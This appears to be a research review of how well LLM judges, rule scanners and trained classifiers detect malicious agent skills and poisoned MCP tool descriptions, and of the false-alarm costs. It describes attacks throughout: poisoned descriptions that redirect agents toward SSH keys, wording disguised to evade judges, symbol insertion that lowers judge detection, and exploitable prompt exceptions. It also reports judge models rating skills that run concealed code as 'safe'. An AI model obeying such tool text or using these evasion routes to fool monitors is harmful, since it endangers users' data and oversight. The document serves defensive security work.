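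- **No direct harm (20).** One script changed the source from which the computer would install software in future. The model acknowledged that this could bring in tampered packages, but the change did no damage by itself.
- **Conditional approval (19).** The model advised the user to remove the dangerous part before installing the skill, but did not block it. One such skill downloaded and ran code that nobody had checked.

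The first reason is especially dangerous because real attacks such as ClawHavoc keep their malware outside the skill. A judge that flags a skill only if its folder contains malicious code will pass these skills, even when it detects the instruction to download the malware.

AI-Infra-Guard's stated reasons for dismissing findings were similar. It dismissed 90 because there was no code to examine and 65 because it found no clear route to harm. It classed another 120 as outside its scope, including instructions that biased company valuations, which it labelled a compliance issue. It classed the behaviour in 20 as legitimate. The last 29 appeared at an early stage but were missing from the final report, with no explanation.

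In skillspector, the dismissals come from the model's review, which keeps only the findings it can confirm with enough confidence. In 109 cases, the fixed rules alone would have blocked the skill, but the review let it through. Most of these cases involved Qwen3.6.

The presentation skill from Wu and colleagues' test is perhaps the clearest example. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received evidence that the skill decoded and ran concealed code, but both labelled it "safe", with stated confidence of 82% and 85%. Both gave an innocent reason for the code's capabilities without establishing what the concealed text contained. Sonnet's reason was that the capabilities were "necessary for its core functionality". The fixed rules overrode the models and labelled the skill malicious.

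If bad reasons for dismissal cause misses, telling the judge not to use them should help. Yang and colleagues added guidance to skill-vetter's prompt that ruled out these four reasons, along with common causes of false alarms. On the benchmark they had not used in their error analysis, GPT-5.4 then missed about 20 fewer of the 154 malicious skills and DeepSeek-V4 about 38 fewer, while Qwen3.6 missed about five more. The explanation seems right for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4, but both still missed many attacks.

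### The description looks ordinary

In SafeMCP, disguised wording got some attacks past the judges. In an October 2026 test reported in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), prompt-based detectors flagged between 0% and about 4% of malicious descriptions written to look ordinary. A stricter prompt probably wouldn't solve this, because it would also flag honest descriptions that resemble the malicious ones.

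### Does self-assessment add a shared weakness?

In self-assessment, the same model reads the tool's text twice, once to screen the tool and once to use it. Wording that misleads the model in one role may also mislead it in the other. If so, the screen would tend to miss the attacks that are most likely to work on the agent.

The size of this effect depends on how often the agent and the judge fail on the same attacks. Suppose an agent obeys 30% of a set of attacks and a judge misses 20%. If the failures are independent, 6% of the attacks get past the judge and succeed. If the agent obeys every attack that the judge misses, 20% succeed, even though the judge's detection rate is the same.

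The SafeMCP models sometimes obeyed direct attacks that they always recognised when acting as judges, so the attacks a model obeys clearly do not overlap completely with those it misses as a judge. Screening therefore gives some protection even when the same model acts as both judge and agent.

However, attackers can manipulate judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the research, describes an attack that inserts extra symbols into harmful text to confuse the model that checks it. The attack lowered detection of unsafe text by an average of 12% across ten judges, including GPT-4 and Claude. One judge's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5% when the attack was combined with a particular jailbreak.

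*ScopeJudge* (2026) proposes describing this exposure as the share of a judge's input that an attacker may control. A judge that decides whether an agent's next action is allowed can keep that share close to zero by reading only the operator's policy, the user's request and the action, but it then misses the information in the tools' output. A judge of tools can't keep the share that low, because the text it must assess comes from the possible attacker.

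Using a different model as the judge might reduce the overlap, but the optimised descriptions in the experiment with eight prompting strategies showed that models from different developers can share weaknesses too. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that criticism by another model did 2.3 times worse than a model's audit of its own work, and attributes this to similar safety training. Similar training could explain why a second model did no better, but not why it did worse, so something else was probably involved.

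A little evidence also suggests that models are lenient towards their own conclusions. Wu and colleagues asked other models to check the capabilities that their system, running on Opus 4.6, had found in a sample of skills. Two outside models upheld 61.1% of the claims. Adding Opus to the panel raised the figure to 68.9%. Opus may have favoured its own findings, or it may have been more accurate. The two outside models differed from each other by 25 percentage points, much more than the change from adding Opus.

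None of these studies compares a backbone model with an outside judge on the same malicious tools while keeping the agent fixed. The shared weakness is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

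## How often are harmless tools flagged, and what does that cost?

A stricter judge would catch some attacks that current judges miss, but it would also flag more harmless tools. Scanners already flag a large share of the skills on public hubs. Because malicious tools are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Warnings on public hubs

Yang and colleagues collected the security reports that ClawHub publishes about its skills. NVIDIA's skillspector, which combines fixed rules with a language model, advised against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 skills with a usable report and found at least one problem, however minor, in 91.4%. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which relies on a language model, reported a problem rated "high" or worse in 28.0%.

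These percentages include correct warnings about malicious skills, so they are not false-positive rates. But most of skillspector's warnings are probably false. In February, Koi counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 on ClawHub, or about 7.7%. If that share still held and skillspector caught every malicious skill, five out of six of its warnings would be false, and its false-positive rate would be about 41%. The rate was at most 22% in Yang and colleagues' own test, so harmless skills on ClawHub may be harder to judge than those in the test.

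*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes skillspector's findings as advisory and says they do not block installation by themselves. If ClawHub blocked every skill that skillspector advises against, it would lose nearly half its catalogue.

Warning rates also differ widely between marketplaces. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, ClawHub's scanners labelled 46.8% of its skills suspicious, compared with 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub used antivirus results and a language model at the time, while SkillsDirectory used more than 50 fixed rules. Differences between the scanners probably explain the gap at least as much as differences between the skills.

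Holzbauer and colleagues then checked 2,887 flagged pairs of a skill and its GitHub repository to see whether each skill fitted the project around it. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests most of the flags were false, but the researchers use their score to help sort alerts, not as proof that a skill is harmless. An attacker can build a convincing repository. The check also requires a GitHub repository, but ClawHub hosts its skills itself.

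### False alarms in controlled tests

When researchers run scanners on skills they believe to be harmless, the results vary enormously, even for the same scanner.

Three teams tested Cisco's skill-scanner on harmless skills. Yang and colleagues used 591, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 60, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 545. The *MaliciousSkillBench* team is different from the teams that produced MCPTox and MalSkills.

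| Harmless skills in the test | Scanner mode | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 545 | Rules only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 591 | Rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| 60 | Rules only | 91% | 55% (33 skills) |
| 591 | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| 60 | Rules and Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% (40 skills) |

Scanners that used only rules had false-positive rates from 1.1% to 55%, and detection rates rose with them. This range may partly reflect different criteria for counting a skill as flagged. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues counted a skill only if the scanner rated a finding "high" or "critical". For some scanners, Truong-Le and colleagues instead counted alerts and chose a cut-off using a separate set of skills.

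Adding a language model increased false alarms in both tests that included one. In Yang and colleagues' test, the model could not have reduced them, because it can add findings but cannot remove those from the rules. In the smaller test, the detection rate fell when the model was added, which suggests that the cut-offs differed with and without the model, so the increase from 33 to 40 false alarms is weak evidence about the model itself.

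Skillspector's model can also discard findings. With rules alone, the scanner flagged 17.3% of harmless skills. Adding Qwen3.6 lowered that rate, while adding GPT-5.4 raised it.

Of the two detectors that never use a language model, ClawHub's own rule engine flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, while skillscan-security caught 85.1% of the malicious skills but flagged half of the harmless ones.

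### Scanners on real MCP tools

For the MalTool benchmark, Hu and colleagues used 4,846 real tools from 1,147 code repositories as harmless examples. They ran six scanners on these tools and counted how many repositories each flagged. Three of the scanners use a language model: Tencent's A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), AntGroup's MCPScan and Cisco's MCP Scanner. Bandit and Semgrep match code against fixed patterns, and VirusTotal collects verdicts from antivirus programs.

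Tencent's scanner flagged 22% to 47% of the harmless repositories, depending on the tools' purpose, and AntGroup's flagged 26% to 59%. The table gives the averages over all purposes. Its detection column gives the average over 13 kinds of harm, for real tools into which the researchers had inserted a harmful function.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious tools detected | Harmless repositories flagged |
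|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent A.I.G | Language model | 37% | 38% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | Language model | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Language model | 37% | 0.6% |
| Bandit | Rules | 86% | 63% |
| Semgrep | Rules | 43% | 17% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus programs | 0.3% | 0% |
| Flagged by any of the six | Combined | 92% | 66% |

Tencent's and AntGroup's scanners flagged about the same share of malicious tools as of harmless repositories, so their warnings were almost no help in telling the two apart in this test. The comparison is rough because detections were counted per tool and false alarms per repository. Cisco's scanner detected as many malicious tools with almost no false alarms, but its detections were concentrated in a few kinds of harm. It caught 80% to 90% of the tools that sent data to an attacker or saved it for later theft, but none of those that hijacked the computer's graphics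 processor.

High false-positive rates also inflate detection rates in a test like this. If a scanner flags something in the original, harmless code, it will usually flag the malicious version for the same reason, and this counts as a detection even though the scanner missed the attack.

Two of the researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen tools that at least one scanner had flagged, and found no explicitly malicious behaviour. The true share of explicitly malicious tools among all flagged tools is therefore very likely below 1.5%.

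### Why harmless tools look malicious

Yang and colleagues examined up to three findings behind each false alarm in their test, 2,790 in all. The table separates scans that used only rules from those that used a language model. Two of the four model-based detectors also run rules, so some findings in the right-hand column come from rules.

| Reason for the flag | Rules only | With a language model |
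|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local files | 48% | 32% |
| Code that an attacker might exploit | 17% | 19% |
| Behaviour that differs from what the skill declares | 4% | 16% |
| Text that resembles an instruction to the agent | 14% | 9% |
| Installing software or running remote code | 10% | 9% |
| Content that the scanner could not inspect | 2% | 8% |
| Other | 5% | 7% |

The most common mistake is treating a powerful function as malicious. For example, a skill called clawcall, which makes phone calls for the user, was flagged for sending its access key to the ClawCall service, although that service had issued the key and needs it to recognise the customer. Nearly half of the findings about credentials and local files involved ordinary exchanges like this one.

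A judge that reads only descriptions is especially likely to make this mistake. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's MCP Scanner, using GPT-5.4 to judge tool descriptions. The scanner flagged 32 of 130 servers in which two experts had found no exploitable weakness of the kinds under study, and 35 of 130 servers that did have such a weakness, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups. Sun and colleagues attribute the false alarms to tools whose legitimate functions are powerful, and most of the misses to flaws visible only in the code.

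These servers were labelled for vulnerability, not malice. A vulnerable server has a flaw that somebody else could exploit, even if its developer is honest. But a judge looking for malice would face the same difficulty, since a tool that runs any command on the user's computer sounds dangerous no matter who wrote it. Cisco's scanner did much better on Hu and colleagues' harmless tools, perhaps because it ran with different settings.

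Many judges also mistake badly made tools for malicious ones. When detectors in Yang and colleagues' test flagged code as exploitable, 54% of the findings concerned operations that used only local input, such as a file the user had chosen. Another 45% misread the code or text, for example by treating an example in the documentation as a command that would run. Only 1% involved input that an attacker could control, and even those findings showed a possible weakness rather than malice.

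Poor documentation also causes false alarms. Of the findings that reported a mismatch between declared and actual behaviour, 43% were correct that the two differed, but the cause was something like an exaggerated description or overly broad permissions. In 18%, the developer had not listed the skill's permissions. The rest were wrong or poorly supported. Mismatch findings make up a larger share of the model-based false alarms, mainly because skillspector makes a separate model call to look for them.

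Language models also flag tools that fall short of the models' own standards, even when the shortcomings are not evidence of an attack. For example, skillspector, running with GPT-5.4, flagged a trading skill called vibetrader because it lacked risk warnings and did not ask for confirmation before live trades. Those may be fair criticisms of the product.

### Descriptions are full of instructions

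Tool descriptions often contain commands because they include instructions for when and how a model should use the tool. A rule that flags commands will therefore flag many harmless descriptions.

In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran the rule-based part of Cisco's MCP Scanner on 33 servers with 433 tools. The scanner raised 27 flags, but Cankurt considered only six to be real security concerns. Most of those six involve powerful features, such as running arbitrary database commands, and none of the six shows that a developer meant harm.

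All eight flags for "prompt injection" were false. They came from ordinary directions to use one tool before another, such as "You MUST call this function first". A different rule flagged a browser tool because its description mentioned script tags, even though it said the tool removes them. Cankurt's figure of 78% false positives is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless tools that were flagged. It also comes from one person's review of a small sample.

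Language models account for context better than fixed rules do, but they also flag harmless tools. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a skill instructed the agent not to ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3. The instruction only moved the agent on to the next step of a longer job, but the detector flagged it as an attempt to bypass the user's approval.

Detectors trained on examples can also flag harmless tools whose wording is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words in skills from several collections. On new skills from the same collections, the best classifier flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. On skills from collections left out of training, it flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones and still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones. Most of the false alarms came from a single collection, so the figure depends heavily on which collections the researchers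 left out. These classifiers are much simpler than language models, but any detector tuned on a narrow set of examples may have the same problem.

### When malicious tools are rare, most alarms are false

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a screen from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all tools that are malicious and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless and flagged.

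In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, a base rate of 0.16%. Suppose a registry screened all of them with the best detector in Yang and colleagues' test, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which detected 93.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
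|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 146 | 11 | 157 |
| Harmless skills | about 6,190 | about 92,030 | 98,223 |

Of about 6,330 alarms, only 146 would be real, which is a precision of 2.3%, or one in 43. A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 157 malicious skills at the same false-positive rate would raise precision only to 2.5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%, roughly one fortieth of its measured value.

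The survey's first stage shows that this is realistic. Liu and colleagues selected 4,287 suspicious skills, using fixed patterns and having GPT-5.2 read the skills' instructions. They eventually confirmed 3.7% of them as malicious.

The same detector would look much better where malicious skills are more common:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.16% (the survey) | 2.3% |
| 1% (an assumption) | 13% |
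| 7.7% (ClawHub in mid-February 2026) | 55% |

A detector whose flags would nearly all be false alarms in an ordinary registry could therefore be right about more than half of the tools it flags on a hub under attack.

The screen is still useful despite its low precision. At the survey's base rate, about one skill in 630 is malicious, but among skills that pass the screen, it would be about one in 8,400. A user who can choose between several similar skills loses little by avoiding the flagged ones.

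With about 42 false alarms for every true one, rejecting every flagged skill makes sense only if installing a malicious skill does more than 42 times as much harm as giving up a harmless one. That is probably true of a spreadsheet skill with a dozen substitutes, since a harmless one is easy to replace and a malicious one could steal the user's passwords. It may not be true of a company's only connection to its own database.

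### Is 157 the right number?

The survey could have undercounted malicious skills, because Liu and colleagues ran only the 4,287 skills selected by their first stage, for at most 60 seconds each. They later reviewed a sample of 413 skills that they had run but not confirmed as malicious. About 2% were attacks that could be detected only over more than one session, which would mean roughly 80 more malicious skills among all the unconfirmed ones. Another 93% contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, which had not activated during the run. If a tenth of all the unconfirmed skills with dormant triggers were malicious, the total would more than triple.

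The number of malicious skills could also be lower, since Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 of the same 157 when they checked the labels. With 95, the precision in the example falls to 1.4%.

The registries removed all 157 skills, which Liu and colleagues take as independent confirmation of their labels, but a registry may remove a reported skill just to be safe. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions. Liu and colleagues looked for behaviour such as hidden functions or unauthorised data transfers, together with signs of deliberate abuse, whereas Yang and colleagues asked whether the skill was designed to compromise its user.

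The base rate also changes quickly. A single attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills. The survey took place just before the ClawHavoc campaign became public, and it didn't cover ClawHub or MCP servers. A 1% base rate is therefore quite possible in some places, but precision would still be only about 13%.

### What one user sees

A user has far fewer tools than a registry, but false alarms add up for users too. If an agent has 20 harmless tools, each with a 6.3% chance of being flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

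1 − (1 − 0.063)^20 ≈ 0.73

By contrast, 20 randomly chosen skills have about a 3% chance of including a malicious one at the survey's base rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.15%, the chance of at least one false alarm would also be about 3%.

Real errors are not independent. Judges often flag tools that handle credentials or run commands, so a user who connects many cloud services may get several false alarms, while a user with a few text-editing tools may get none. This makes the 73% uncertain but doesn't change the average of about 1.3 false alarms per 20 tools.

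Repeated screening may flag more harmless tools. When Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter repeatedly, its verdict changed for between 2.5% and 33% of the skills, depending on the collection. A host that screens its tools again after every update gives each harmless tool another chance to be flagged.

### What happens at a strict threshold

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it can also make the detector miss more attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested how many attacks 15 small trained classifiers and two language-model judges still caught when false alarms were kept rare. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the skill survey.) The detectors screened the text that tools return, not the tools themselves.

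Liu started with two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which specify the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without an attack, so the outputs were certain to be harmless, then planted malicious instructions in the data and ran the calls again. A third test, BIPIA, contains instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

The table shows the share of attacks that some of the detectors caught at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless texts. The last two rows show general-purpose language models, which also received the user's request.

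| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it makes some detectors miss almost every attack. At its normal threshold, PIGuard caught about 73% of the AgentDojo attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless outputs, it caught almost none of the attacks. Under the same limit, Horizon-Labs still caught most of the attacks in both sets of agent tasks.

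Liu attributes the difference mainly to training. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, the test on which it did best. Horizon-Labs was trained on texts that resemble tool output, although Liu found no overlap between the three tests and the training sources that could be checked. PIGuard had also seen many of the τ-bench attacks in training, but as short prompts, and it detected them no better than attacks it had never seen.

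The two judges ranked in the middle on the agent tasks. Both are small models from 2024, and Liu tried only one prompt, so a current model might do considerably better.

Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench as well, but a good detection rate in one benchmark did not reliably predict a good rate in the other. False-positive rates on ordinary prose also failed to predict those on tool output. ProtectAI v2, a widely used classifier, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench. Anyone who runs an agent can measure the false-positive rate on the agent's own tool output without any examples of attacks.

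The format of the text also affects how often harmless outputs are flagged. A classifier called Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless τ-bench outputs when Liu labelled them "other" and 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results.

These detection rates are optimistic because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure false alarms, and the attacks were not adapted to the detectors. Even a 1% false-positive rate would be too high for the survey of skills, where it would have to be about seven times lower for half of the alarms to be real.

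### Lost tasks, review time and ignored warnings

A single false alarm can stop a whole task. Correctly solving an AgentDojo task takes about three and a half tool calls on average, and Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless tool outputs. At its normal threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, which blocked 59.8% of the tasks. In one blocked task, the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill, and PIGuard rated the message "Password updated" as certain to be an attack.

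The better detectors blocked far fewer tasks. In τ-bench, the two language-model judges flagged about 5% of harmless outputs and blocked 9% to 10% of tasks. Horizon-Labs blocked no tasks in AgentDojo and 1.6% in τ-bench. A host can save some blocked tasks by asking the user to approve the flagged output instead of dropping it, but the user then has to check it.

Assuming ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 1,000 hours to check the roughly 6,330 alarms in the registry example, or about seven hours for each malicious skill found. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of ClawHub in which researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. They warn that this isn't the full number, because they did not have time to review every skill their detectors had flagged.

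Running the skills first reduces the number of alarms, but those that remain still need review. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 762 skills behaved suspiciously when run in an isolated environment. Two researchers each reviewed all 762 and did not confirm 605 of them as malicious. Most of those 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

Expert review doesn't always settle whether a flagged tool is malicious either. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports on 359 flags from a system that picks out suspicious passages for a language model to judge. Reviewers classed 131 of the skills as malicious, 80 as tools for security testing or similar work, and 27 as false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121, about a third of the total. At least 36% of the flags were correct, compared with 2.3% in the registry example,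 which shows that a more selective system can produce a list worth reading.

A warning also protects only the people who act on it. If users ignored half of all warnings, whether true or false, a screen that detects 93% of malicious tools would stop fewer than half of them. At the survey's base rate, about 98% of warnings would be false, so users who ignored them would learn from experience to keep doing so.

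## What works better than a bare yes-or-no question?

A bare yes-or-no question leaves the meaning of "malicious" up to the judge. The easiest improvement is to explain the term in the prompt. Other approaches are to train a detector on labelled examples, read the agent's internal state, or limit what a malicious tool can do whether or not anyone detects it.

### Telling the judge what counts as an attack

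Yang and colleagues divided their added guidance for skill-vetter into two blocks.

One block rules out the four reasons skill-vetter had given for dismissing attacks it had identified. For example, a skill without code can still be malicious, so the judge should consider what would happen if someone followed the skill's instructions. The judge must also assess the skill as supplied, so advising the user to delete a dangerous line no longer counts as a reason to approve it.

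The other block lists seven exceptions for common false alarms. Sending a key to a service does not count as theft unless the judge can identify an unauthorised recipient or purpose. Exploitable code, vague descriptions, broad permissions and missing warnings do not justify rejection by themselves.

The researchers compared the original and refined prompts using three models and three sets of skills, with three runs each. Two sets contained 300 new skills each, one from MalSkillBench and the other from SkillTrustBench. Both benchmarks had also supplied skills for the error analysis. The third set, SkillSafetyBench, had not been used in that analysis. The table gives the mean F1 before and after the prompts were refined.

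| | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | SkillSafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.878 → 0.905 | 0.952 → 0.966 | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.867 → 0.933 | 0.962 → 0.971 | 0.496 → 0.723 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.784 → 0.950 | 0.846 → 0.946 | 0.772 → 0.877 |

F1 rose in eight of the nine settings. The largest gain, 22.7 points for DeepSeek-V4 on SkillSafetyBench, is the least certain, because the number of missed attacks varied a lot between runs. The only decline, for Qwen3.6, is about as large as the normal variation between runs.

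Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On SkillTrustBench, GPT-5.4 flagged 53 of 150 harmless skills with the original prompt and 15 with the refined one. False alarms did not increase in any setting, but missed attacks increased slightly in three.

The refined prompt needs no new access and adds little to the cost of a scan, which was about 0.7 cents per skill with DeepSeek-V4. But it doesn't make up for a weak judge. Qwen3.6 still missed 74% of the attacks on SkillSafetyBench.

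The exceptions could also help an attacker who knows about them. Under one of them, installing necessary packages from trusted repositories such as npm counts as harmless, and an uninspected archive alone is a reason for uncertainty, not rejection. Yet postmark-mcp was an npm package, and ClawHavoc hid its Windows trojan in a password-protected archive. A judge could still reject such skills on other evidence, but the tests did not include attacks written to exploit the new prompt.

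### A perfect score on 100 skills

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, use a more elaborate prompt. The judge reads the skill's instructions, code and settings, lists its findings and chooses between "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious". It also rates the skill from 0 to 3 on five questions:

- How easily can a user's text redirect the skill (*r*)?
- How sensitive is the data it handles (*d*)?
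- How hard are its actions to undo (*u*)?
- How far could the harm spread (*s*)?
- How much more dangerous does it become in combination with other skills (*c*)?

A formula turns the ratings into a risk score from 0 to 10:

risk = (2*r* + 1.5*d* + 1.5*u* + 2*s* + 2*c*) / 2.7

This score measures how much harm a skill could do, so it tends to be high for the powerful but legitimate tools that already cause many false alarms. In the paper's own example, a hypothetical skill that searches a mailbox and deletes messages at the user's request gets ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, for a risk of 7.2, or "high", although nothing in the example suggests bad intent.

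In a test on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, the system classified every skill correctly. A language model given a simple prompt and no examples caught 74% of the malicious ones. Judging by its precision, it also flagged about nine of the harmless ones.

A perfect score on so few skills leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a detector gets all *n* cases right, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is approximately:

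*n* / (*n* + 3.84)

This gives 95% for the 78 malicious skills and 85% for the 22 harmless ones. The result is therefore compatible with a detector that misses 5% of attacks and flags 15% of harmless skills. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' survey, about 99% of that detector's warnings would be false. To show a false-positive rate below 1%, the system would need to classify about 380 harmless skills without a false alarm.

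Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports no false alarms, which would make the precision 1, but it gives a precision of 0.96. With 78 correct detections, 0.96 would mean three false alarms among the 22 harmless skills.

The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. Among four models compared on the same labelled set, detection rates ranged from 35% for Mixtral to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B, so none matched the perfect score. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several judges. On the project's public leaderboard, which covers skills from a real marketplace, the system labelled the skill "vulnerable" in 39% of 1,299 evaluations. That label is broader than "malicious", but the result suggests the system gives many more warnings outside the small test.

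### Training a detector on labelled skills

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small language model on 6,814 labelled skills from MaliciousSkillBench. The model, which has about 2 billion parameters, reads SKILL.md followed by the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious." It then produces three numbers, for how strongly the text contradicts the sentence (*c*), supports it (*e*) or does neither (*n*). The suspicion score is:

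score = exp(*e*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*e*) + exp(*n*))

By default, SkillScreen flags any skill that scores at least 0.5. Training took less than four hours on part of one data-centre graphics processor. Without this training, the same model caught only 4.2% of the malicious skills in the main test.

That test contained 1,500 malicious and 447 harmless skills, and none of the malicious ones belonged to an attack family that appeared in training. Another test, which required separate training runs, used 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from sources absent from training. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

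| Detector | New attack families | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules (skillspector) | 10.5% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% / 2.9% | 28.8% / 0.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% / 28.0% | 36.4% / 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% / 0.7% | 42.8% / 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 71.1% / 1.3% | 33.7% / 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight labelled examples | 87.9% / 2.5% | 60.4% / 2.2% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% / 3.3% | 97.3% / 36.0% |

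Eight examples helped GPT-5.5 much more than reasoning did. In both tests, reasoning slightly raised false alarms and lowered the detection rate.

At these thresholds, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms than SkillScreen but missed many more attacks. SkillScreen raises fewer false alarms when both have to catch the same share of attacks. To detect 95.6% of the attacks from new families, GPT-5.5 would have to flag 34.7% of harmless skills, compared with 2% to 4% for SkillScreen. To detect 99%, SkillScreen would have to flag 22.6% of harmless skills, and every prompted judge at least 86.8%. This is partly because the judges' stated probabilities took only 13 to 60 different values, which prevented fine adjustment of their thresholds.

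The better choice therefore depends on how rare malicious skills are. If one skill in 100 were malicious, about half of GPT-5.5's warnings would be correct at the default thresholds, compared with fewer than a quarter of SkillScreen's. But GPT-5.5 would miss 28% of the attacks, while SkillScreen would miss 4%.

New sources hurt SkillScreen's performance far more than new attacks did. Its false-positive rate rose from 3.3% to 36.0% on skills from new sources, probably because it had seen too few kinds of harmless skill. Huang and colleagues set its high-recall thresholds for this test using harmless skills that came almost entirely from a single benchmark.

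In one of the new sources, harmless and malicious skills follow the same template and differ only in their commands, such as one that shows free disk space and one that deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless skills and all 90 malicious ones, while GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones. On the other 455 harmless skills, which describe security tools, SkillScreen flagged between 17% and 30%, depending on the training run, and GPT-5.5 flagged 1.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to train on harmless skills from more sources.

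SkillScreen is cheap to run. It scores 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of a graphics processor, while GPT-5.5 and Grok cost between $4.30 and $8.80 to score the same number. But it reads only SKILL.md, and detection fell from 96.6% to 67.5% when the researchers rewrote 200 malicious skills to move the commands into a separate script and make the remaining text sound neutral.

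### Tracing which tool influenced a call

A judge that reads a tool's text has to predict whether the text will mislead the agent. A defender with access to the agent's model can instead look for signs that the text has already misled the agent. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to what a model writes next. Its lead author also led the work on MCPTox.

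In a normal call, the model's attention goes mainly to the user's request and the description of the tool it is calling. When a poisoned description causes the call, the model pays unusually strong attention to a tool that it isn't calling. MindGuard checks for this before the call runs:

1. **Divide the text.** The program locates the user's request, each tool's description, any earlier results, and the name and arguments of the new call.
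2. **Remove noise.** Some tokens attract strong attention from everywhere, whatever they mean. The program finds these "attention sinks" and ignores them.
3. **Measure influence.** For each part of the context, the program squares the attention weights between that part and the call, then adds them up. Squaring keeps many tiny weights from adding up to a large total.
4. **Compare.** For every tool that the model is not calling, the program calculates a ratio:

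ratio = influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

Suppose a user asks for a new folder, but the model starts to read an SSH key. If the influence is 0.6 for a poisoned tool that the model isn't calling, 0.1 for the user's request and 0.3 for the file-reading tool, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and name the poisoned tool as its source. (These numbers are invented.)

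Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard mainly on cases from MCPTox. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the results were:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls detected | Normal calls flagged, with a poisoned tool present | Normal calls flagged, with no poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The detection rates come from only 68 poisoned calls, and the last column comes from 479 normal ones. Across seven model settings, MindGuard correctly classified between 89.0% and 98.8% of calls made with a poisoned tool in the context. When it detected an attack, it identified the poisoned tool at least 95.5% of the time, so the user knows which one to remove. It adds less than a second and needs no extra model calls.

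However, MindGuard needs access to the model's attention weights, so only the company that runs the model, or someone running an open-weight model themselves, can use it. A person using a commercial model over the internet cannot add it.

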